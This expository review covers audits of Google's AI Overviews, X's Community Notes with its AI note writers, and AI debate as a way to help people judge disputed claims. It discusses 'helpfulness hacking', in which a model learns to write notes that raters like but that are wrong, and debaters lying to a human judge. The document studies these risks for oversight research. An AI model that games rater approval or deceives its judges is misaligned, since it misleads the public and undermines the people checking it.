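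A grounding check would pass a false claim if the cited source supports it, as in an example from *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Star. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot dog eating championship in South Dakota, with himself in first place. A day later, Google put him first in a list of tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his win.

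Google can also find the right page and misreport it. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

Auditors can check grounding for almost any question because they need only the cited pages, whereas measuring correctness requires an answer key. But the result is only as reliable as those pages, and language models wrote some of them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. An AI-text detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such pages can be accurate, but if one repeats a falsehood that another model invented, a grounding check will count the page as support for that falsehood.

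### Three audits with different results

Oumi's audit for *The New York Times* used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote with known answers. In early 2026, after Google moved overviews to its Gemini 3 model, about 91% of the overviews Oumi could assess contained the correct answer. The 91% figure covers only the answer to the question, so an overview could pass with errors in the surrounding details. The cited sources supported 67% of all claims, and 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.

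In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues ran searches in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. After correcting for their judge's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could score.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 4,326 factual questions | 55,393 trending queries | 3,611 health questions |
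| Unit counted | Claim | Claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Text the judge used | Passages that Google's links point to | All retrieved pages cited in the overview | Retrieved pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Supported | 67% | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Part of the apparent conflict between "39% trustworthy" and "89% supported" comes from comparing whole overviews with individual claims. An overview with 13 claims is fully supported only if all 13 are, so although Xu and colleagues found support for 89.0% of claims, only 41.9% of overviews were fully supported. (If failures were independent, the figure would be about 22%, so they must cluster in certain overviews.) In Oumi's audit, 44% of the correct overviews were fully supported, so the two audits are close on whole overviews.

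Harder questions seem to explain only a small part of the gap that remains at the level of claims. The HealthBench questions do look harder, with a typical length of 31 words, while over half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sports. But among Agnoli and colleagues' questions, the uncorrected support rate fell only from 52.2% for the simplest to 46.3% for the most complex. Health is not an unusually bad topic for overviews either. It had the highest support rate of any topic in Xu and colleagues' audit, 94.8%, though from only 74 overviews.

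The rules about which evidence counts probably matter more. Suppose Google cites the right page under the wrong bullet point. Xu and colleagues' judge could still find the support, because it searched every retrieved page that the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues' judge would mark the statement unsupported, because it used only the pages attached to that statement. Oumi's rule was the narrowest, using only the passages that Google's links highlighted, so support in the next paragraph of the same page didn't count.

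The audits also differed in how they treated advice. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Xu and colleagues told the model to leave out advice, so their audit would probably not have tested that sentence.

Pages that the software couldn't read may instead have raised the unsupported rate. Xu and colleagues did not download posts from Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, so a claim that relied on one of them could count as unsupported. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather pages caused a similar problem, because the forecasts had often changed by the time the software saved them. The researchers' university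 reports that they regard 11% as an upper limit for these reasons (WashU, 2026).

Agnoli and colleagues excluded a statement if an unreadable page might have supported it. Applying the same rule to the trending queries would raise Xu and colleagues' support rate and widen the gap between the audits. Agnoli and colleagues' 56.7% figure also excludes factual statements to which Google attached no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews.

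### How well the auditors checked their judges

HallOumi, the judge in the health audit, is a model that Oumi released for checking text against sources. Agnoli and colleagues labelled 100 statements by hand, and HallOumi's output matched their labels on 81. In 16 of the 19 mismatches, the human label was "supported" and HallOumi's was not.

They corrected the estimate with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which raised it from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. If the 100 statements were a random sample, the difference estimator would give a similar figure, about 60%. But only one person labelled each statement, so the check doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

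Oumi used HallOumi++, a newer, unreleased version. If that judge was also too strict, the 67% is too low. Oumi describes a hand check of 25 accurate overviews in which the judge made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This offers limited reassurance because the sample is small and Oumi's description refers to "HallOumi", so it is unclear which version people tested.

Xu and colleagues had two people check 100 of their judge's verdicts, 20 for each label. After the two resolved their disagreements, the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 98. Both errors were too generous, one on a claim the judge labelled "clear" and one on a claim it labelled "vague". It wrongly rejected none of the 60 claims it marked as unsupported, whereas most of HallOumi's mistakes were wrong rejections.

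Those two errors matter more than a score of 98 out of 100 suggests, because 89% of all verdicts had one of these two labels. If one in 20 such claims were actually unsupported, the overall unsupported rate would be about 15%. The paper doesn't specify whether the two claims were unsupported or just less clearly supported than the judge rated them, and 20 checks per label are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Still, 11% is an upper limit only with respect to missing and outdated pages, and it could be too low if the judge was lenient.

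The design of the check may also have hidden some mistakes. The two people compared each claim with the pages the judge had matched to it, but the judge's instructions were to list no pages for an "omitted" claim. Unless they searched all the cited pages themselves, they could have missed support that the judge had also missed.

Both teams have published their code and data, so someone could run both judges on the same overviews, with the same rule about which pages count, and find out how much of the gap comes from the judges.

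### Do better citations mean better answers?

Agnoli and colleagues could also test whether grounded answers were more accurate, because physicians had written a marking scheme for each HealthBench question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost most of the accuracy points by leaving something out.

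An overview's support rate had almost no relationship with its combined score for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for overviews with citations.

Measurement error could have hidden a weak relationship. The judge could score only about four statements in the average overview with citations, and its verdicts differed from people's on about one in five. Agnoli and colleagues suggest another explanation: Gemini may answer largely from what it learned in training and find matching citations afterwards.

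According to Google's documentation, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, the model writes a response using search results and then links to pages that support it, so the linked pages may not be the ones it used to write the answer. Readers can't take good citations as a sign that a health answer is accurate.

For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. This is the audit's most alarming result, but it is less certain than it looks because GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was not tested on the criteria behind it, which were written for individual questions. On general criteria shared by many questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

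In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. They compared each AI overview with the featured snippet, an extract from a single web page that Google sometimes shows on the same results page, and did nearly all of the grading without AI judges. When both appeared, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. This test doesn't require an answer key, because if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but it can't detect an error that both answers share.

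The audits seem to disagree about whether overviews cite better sources than ordinary results, but much of the difference comes from which ordinary results they use for comparison. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of results, where about half the links led to social media and other user-written content. When they used only the top three results, which people are most likely to see, the ordinary links were slightly more credible. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited slightly worse pages than the top five ordinary results, by four of six measures.

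### Google's objections to the Oumi study

Besides objecting to Oumi's answer key and choice of questions, Google complained that the study "uses one AI to grade another", according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

Oumi replied about the answer key that Google prefers its own fact-checked version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter of the original questions. Oumi added that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. Wrong answers in the key therefore probably changed the 91% figure by only a few points.

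This reply doesn't address the complaint that SimpleQA is unlike real searches, because Google's version uses the same kind of question. SimpleQA is also unusually hard because it contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. So Overviews probably make fewer errors on ordinary factual questions.

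The objection to AI judges is weaker as a general principle. According to its own documentation, Google uses automated checks before and after each model update to test whether sources support individual claims in its answers. Oumi also argued that an auditor can measure a judge's errors by hand and adjust for them. That is correct, but checking 25 overviews provides a weak basis for the adjustment.

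These objections apply less to Oumi's comparison over time, because a flawed answer key or a strict judge should affect both rounds. Between October 2025 and February 2026, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct overviews that were not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from roughly 54% to about 40%.

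### Are there millions of errors an hour?

TechSpot calculated that users could see more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that people ask questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

Only 13.7% of Xu and colleagues' trending queries produced an overview. The share is probably higher for ordinary searches, because their sample was full of short queries about sport. Overviews appeared for only 3.4% of two-word queries but 64.7% of questions. In an experiment that recorded volunteers' own searches in January and February 2026, about 42% triggered an overview (Agarwal and Sen, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). The share has apparently grown since then, to over 80% according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google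 Webmaster Report* (2026).

The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. The third column uses Oumi's error rate of 9%, and the last uses a hypothetical rate of 1% for overviews in ordinary use.

| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews an hour | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | Wrong answers an hour at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7.0 million | 0.8 million |
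| 42% | 240 million | 22 million | 2.4 million |
| 80% | 457 million | 41 million | 4.6 million |
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million | 5.7 million |

"Millions an hour" is therefore plausible under most of these assumptions, but "tens of millions" requires both wide coverage and an error rate close to the one for SimpleQA. The error rate is now the bigger gap in the evidence. An auditor could narrow it by having people check the answers to a random sample of real searches, which Agarwal and Sen's software could supply with the volunteers' consent.

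### Fewer people open the sources

Errors matter less if readers check the cited pages, but overviews make readers less likely to open any page. The Pew comparison described earlier could not show that the overviews caused this, but Agarwal and Sen could, because they randomly assigned who saw the overviews.

The researchers recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a computer and had them install a browser extension. For two weeks, 396 people saw Google as usual, while the extension hid the AI overviews from another 374 and moved the other results up to fill the space. The extension recorded when an overview would have appeared, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. The remaining participants used Google's AI Mode, but so many dropped out that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

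When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who couldn't, a drop of 38%. The count included clicks on links inside the overview but not on advertisements. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with overviews and 54% without. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which would be expected if the overviews caused the difference. After a revision in June 2026, the estimated drop was 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

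The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where people made 0.32 clicks with the overview and 0.60 without it. Overviews lower down made no difference. Moving the top overviews down might therefore restore some clicks, but the experiment didn't test this. Google chooses where each overview goes, and the searches that get one lower down may differ in other ways.

The lost clicks also mean lost income for many of the websites that supply the answers, since Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cited. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen report almost identical satisfaction in the two groups, so a better search experience does not appear to make up for the lost visits. People who clicked through from a page with an overview also spent no longer on the websites they visited. Over 95% of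 participants either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure, so few can have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

None of this shows whether overviews leave people better informed. The Decoder points out that Oumi's study didn't test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary results, and neither did Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Researchers could test this with the same extension by giving both groups factual questions to look up and comparing how many each group answers correctly.

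## Accepting a correction when people who usually disagree agree on it

An audit of AI Overviews needs someone to decide what is true, such as a physician, a fact-checker or whoever wrote the answer key. Community Notes, the correction system on X, works without a central checker. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

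Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. By June 2026 about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). X publishes the algorithm and its data, so researchers can rerun the system and check its decisions.

### How the model scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model, which X's researchers set out in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts each rating as a sum:

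Predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm uses only the ratings, without labels marking raters as left or right, and searches for the numbers that best reproduce those ratings. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale. If only people at one end of the scale like a note, the last term accounts for their high ratings and the note's helpfulness stays low.

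Suppose the general average is 0.2, every rater's leniency is zero, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Suppose also that 90 left-wing and 10 right-wing people rate note A, and 50 people from each side rate note B.

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all ratings | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
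| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |

For note A, the left's ratings are 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0 and the right's are 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. Note B has no viewpoint term, so everyone's rating is 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75. A simple average would rank A higher, but the model scores B much higher.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the basic display rule from X's published code and documentation. To be displayed, a note must have a helpfulness above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B meets both conditions and note A meets neither.

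The real algorithm also penalises large numbers. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoints. When either could account for a set of ratings, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute them to viewpoint. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

The viewpoint scale seems to capture politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the scale with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries. The scale matched the main political divide in every country. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 95% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

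### Accurate notes, but few and late

The notes that X shows are mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines, the topic researchers have checked most directly. Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes on this topic and found 97% entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Notes on elections or wars could be less accurate.

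Notes also reduce a post's spread. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme at X, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. In the second study, the odds that an author would delete the post also roughly doubled.

These effects begin only when the note appears, which is usually late. Among notes that X showed in early 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half appeared more than 15 hours after the post, including nearly five hours after someone submitted the note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that only 13.5% of helpful notes appear by the time a post has received half of its eventual attention. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, a 46% cut in the rest reduces the total by only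 about 9%.

Most notes never appear. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, 12.0% reached the display threshold, 2.8% were rejected and 85.2% got no verdict, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Even among posts for which at least five users had requested a note, only 17.1% got one that X showed. As a flagging system, Community Notes therefore seems to have high precision and low recall.

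Some notes also disappear after X has shown them. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024, and 30.2% later stopped being displayed. Ratings increased sharply once a note was visible. People with views similar to the writer's rated it more favorably, while people with opposing views rated it more negatively, and those negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances.

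### AI writes the notes and people rate them

In June 2025, researchers from several universities and X's team proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) argued that people trust notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them. The researchers also proposed training the models on the ratings. A second model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the writing model would be rewarded for drafts with high predicted helpfulness scores.

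X opened the system to AI writers that September. A developer's bot receives posts on which users have requested a note or shown other signs of doubt, such as asking Grok whether the post is true. The bot decides whether a note is needed, searches for evidence and submits a draft. Human raters see the draft labelled as AI-written, and their ratings go through the same model as before.

New bots have to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, including whether the links work and whether the text is abusive. After that, a bot's daily limit depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that reach the threshold minus the number rejected, divided by the number of its recent notes that have enough ratings or a verdict. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

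Early results appear to conflict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of the first seven months by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that 18.0% of AI notes were shown, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In Li and Bakker's field trial, 13.1% of 1,614 AI notes were shown, compared with 18.0% of 1,332 human notes.

R Street compared all AI notes with all human notes, while Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts where their bot had also written one. In R Street's comparison, AI writers worked from posts that users had already questioned, which may be easier to correct. In Li and Bakker's, the bot was at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. People had usually written their notes first, and the typical human note received 51 ratings to the bot's 22.

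To remove the head start, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Across all ratings, the AI notes' advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and shrank towards both political extremes, faster on the right.

By June 2026, X's own AI Community Writer, built on Grok models, was proposing 41% of all notes and writing 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. It therefore used about a quarter as many ratings per note shown as all other writers combined. It saves ratings by skipping posts where a note seems unlikely to be shown and by deleting its own notes when early ratings look bad.

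Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI probably caused much of this, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much. Among posts with a successful note, 42% had only AI notes, which Miller and colleagues interpret as a sign that people saw no need to add their own. But if someone would otherwise have written a note, the AI replaced human work on that post and added no coverage. Human writers still matter, since another 30% of these posts had no AI note.

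The gain in speed is less clear. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But every note then has to wait for raters, and R Street found almost no difference in the time from submission to verdict, with medians of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones.

Since February 2026, X has also tested Collaborative Notes, in which AI drafts a note when a user requests one and raters can suggest changes while they rate it. The usual scoring model still determines whether X shows the resulting note, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

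Community Notes was designed to work without a central checker, but X's own AI now writes about half of its published corrections. Raters can reject those notes, and the Community Writer's code is public, but raters can't vote on notes the AI could have written but didn't. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* raises a related worry, that Musk has deliberately adjusted Grok's politics.

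### Notes on other platforms

Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025. As of late 2026, it runs community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States and is preparing them for Latin America. It began with X's algorithm. *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta's submission to its Oversight Board, describes a newer formula that measures helpfulness and consensus separately and combines them. According to figures cited by Truong and colleagues, Meta's 70,000 contributors wrote about 15,000 notes in their first months, and Meta published roughly 6% of them.

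TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, which had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025, and YouTube has adopted the approach too. Truong and colleagues point out that neither Meta nor TikTok gives outsiders access to its data or algorithm. Researchers therefore can't repeat the studies of X on Meta's platforms or TikTok, and success on X is weak evidence that the other versions work.

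### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between two sides that usually disagree is good evidence for a correction if they tend to make different mistakes. The table uses invented approval rates and assumes that each side judges independently.

| Note | Left approves | Right approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, not divisive | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Inaccurate | 30% | 30% | 9% |
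| Accurate but divisive | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Inaccurate, but fits a myth both sides believe | 80% | 80% | 64% |

When a note needs only one side's approval, the accurate note in the first row is 2.3 times as likely to pass as the inaccurate one below it. Requiring both sides' approval raises this ratio to 5.4. But the accurate, divisive note then passes about as rarely as the inaccurate one, so the absence of a note is very weak evidence of whether a post is true. The last row shows that requiring agreement does not protect against a mistake that both sides share.

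Data from real elections fit the third row. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes were shown, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction in Britain, France and Germany. By contrast, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation were shown. The study didn't check the accuracy of the hidden notes, so election notes might also be worse on average.

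Individual cases show that poor notes can't be the whole explanation. In 2026 a false rumour spread that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of 24,000 votes. None of the roughly fifty notes written to correct it appeared, according to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. DiResta, who studies election rumours, has since built her own AI note writer. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she describes a false story that a politician had been in a mental institution. People and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on it, and about 2% had succeeded when she checked.

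The designers reply that the system's purpose is to earn broad trust. Li and colleagues want to avoid another form of top-down fact-checking, which large parts of the public distrust. This is a reasonable defence of hiding a note that half the audience would dismiss, but it doesn't help undecided readers, who might have believed the note if they had seen it.

Professional fact-checks could narrow the gap. In the United States, notes that cited them succeeded 21.3% of the time, well above average, and the rate was even higher for right-leaning writers. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers because it has notes may therefore make the notes less effective.

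### Coordinated raters

People can also try to get a note hidden. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". X had been showing the note but stopped after about a day. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The appeal may not have caused the note's removal, since almost a third of displayed notes disappeared in the period that Chuai and colleagues studied.

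Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated raters and found that dishonest raters making up 5–20% of the total could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The simulation doesn't measure how often anyone exploits this weakness, and it leaves out account checks that real attackers would have to get past.

X requires contributors to verify a phone number, and its algorithm discounts people whose ratings often conflict with the final outcome. According to documentation from March 2025, X also holds every note for at least 30 minutes before showing it. The delay can last up to three hours if a model predicts, based partly on sudden bursts of ratings, that the note will lose its status. The delay should prevent some of the reversals in the older data, but it would not have stopped the Telegram campaign, which began after the note was visible.

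### Notes written to please raters

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. A similar risk arises when Google trains its ranking systems on the same kind of grades it uses to measure them. One of the Community Writer's models has been trained on what raters previously found helpful, and other models filter its drafts by predicted success. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, this training does not teach the model to avoid it.

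One of X's safeguards is a filter that compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, for example to check that a supposedly old photograph appears in the older article. X also sets a higher bar for a note if raters who would not be expected to object to it mark it as incorrect. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI help as well, including debates between models about a note's merits.

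These measures may work, but Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer by ratings, views and speed, not by whether its notes are true. The 97% accuracy figure comes from a 2024 study, done before X allowed AI writers. Fact-checkers could update it by checking random samples of AI and human notes. If 97% of notes were still accurate, checking 500 of each kind would estimate each rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

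### Too few raters

AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them. In 2025, the numbers of active contributors and ratings had been roughly flat for two years, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it, and 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer.

The designers limit the AI's daily output to stop bots from flooding the system. The Community Writer also deletes some notes early, which frees raters to rate others. Of the ratings its notes receive, 29% go to notes that succeed, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

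But rationing by success rate discourages writers from taking on divisive claims. DiResta's bot was built for election rumours, but it has started writing about health to improve its success rate. Its notes on what causes body odour do well, while raters react very badly to its notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe. The Community Writer has the same incentive on a much larger scale, because its software selects posts by how likely a note on them is to succeed. An accurate note on a divisive subject may therefore never reach the raters, or may be deleted after a handful of hostile ratings.

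## Using AI debate to help people judge disputed claims

People who rate Community Notes often have to judge corrections on subjects they know little about, and some of the system's designers have suggested showing them debates between AI models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this kind of debate in *AI safety via debate*, for questions that a human judge could not settle alone. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Only one side can win, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

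### Why exposing a lie may be easier than finding the truth

Suppose an AI falsely claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them all, but in a version of debate that Irving and colleagues describe, the AI has to state how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If the total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, and the opponent picks a wrong one for the next split. After about 20 splits, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

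The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best strategy for both debaters. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could in principle settle questions as hard as which side wins a long board game under perfect play. They also ran a small test in which an AI judge tried to identify handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images.

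The method depends on evidence that the debaters can't fake. Neither debater could fake a pixel, but in a debate about a health claim, somebody has to be able to verify the quotations and studies. The debaters should also be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Finally, the judge has to follow the argument and accept the conclusion it supports, but people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

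### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people with differing beliefs about COVID-19. They used 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. From a survey of 650 Americans, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

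Each judge first marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them between rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it argued for the wrong side about half the time. The AI systems could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but the judges had to rely on the arguments alone. After the session, they gave a final verdict and confidence rating. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

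| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. Its advantage over a session with the single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but 4.7 points for sceptics, because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

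The 4.7-point gap for the sceptics could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the two methods worked equally well. A figure caption gives a p-value below 0.01 for the same gap, but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives about 0.3, so the caption is probably wrong.

Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by making them less likely to abandon correct answers. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser. They corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions with either method.

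Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. On a scale that combines confidence with correctness, debate moved sceptics 14.6 points towards the truth and mainstream judges 15.3 points. The single adviser moved sceptics 6.9 points towards the truth but mainstream judges 12.6 points away from it.

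The comparison has two weaknesses. All the judges worked with the single adviser first, so they were more practised by the time of the debates. The researchers also chose only 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. The chosen judges' initial accuracy was only slightly higher, so they knew little more at the start, but they may have been better at weighing AI arguments.

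The other weakness is that the adviser was wrong half the time, and few people would consult such an adviser. The published breakdown implies that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, judges would have done better with an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time than with debate. Several of the fact-checking models described earlier were right on more than 80% of claims. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether to trust the adviser, which is the situation that worries alignment researchers.

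### One claim from opening arguments to verdict

One debate was about the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19. The reference label was "false", and the judge, a sceptic, initially agreed, with a confidence of 53.

The debater arguing for "true" cited Britain's blood service, which had found that 43% of male donors and 29% of female donors had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a trial. It also cited a university study in which men produced three times as many antibodies. Its opponent conceded that men may produce more at first, but cited research from the Institut Pasteur and Brunel University showing that men's antibodies decline faster.

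The judge asked whether the men's higher levels were initial or lasting. The "true" debater replied that the claim was about initial levels. Its opponent argued that "often have" implies a lasting difference. The judge then asked the opponent about the limitations of its studies but never got an answer. After the closing arguments, the judge switched to "true" with a confidence of 78, explaining that the opponent had shifted the focus and admitted that the statement was right.

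Debate led this judge to a verdict that is wrong according to the label, but I think the verdict was reasonable. The debaters mostly agreed about the facts and disagreed about whether the claim referred to the first weeks or the following months, and the label doesn't show which period was meant. Some of the 30% of verdicts that counted as wrong after debate may be similar.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests a remedy in which AI systems cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. Here, cooperating debaters might have told the judge that the disagreement depended entirely on the period.

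Another debate worked as intended. A mainstream judge doubted that most recovered patients make antibodies. The debater defending the judge's view cited a study in which 94% of patients had raised antibody levels, but stressed the few who had none. The opposing debater only had to point out that 94% is most patients, and the judge switched to the correct answer.

### AI judges with human personas

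In their other study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI. They gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and told it to judge as that person would. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

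The personas did not make the AI's debate verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating. Persona judges agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of verdicts, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. Given how accurate the people and the persona judges were, they would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the persona results don't show whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one.

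The researchers tested climate claims with AI judges only. A single adviser who was wrong sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. However, GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first. About 80% of the 184 claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored about 80%. It is still unknown how people who doubt climate science would respond to such debates.

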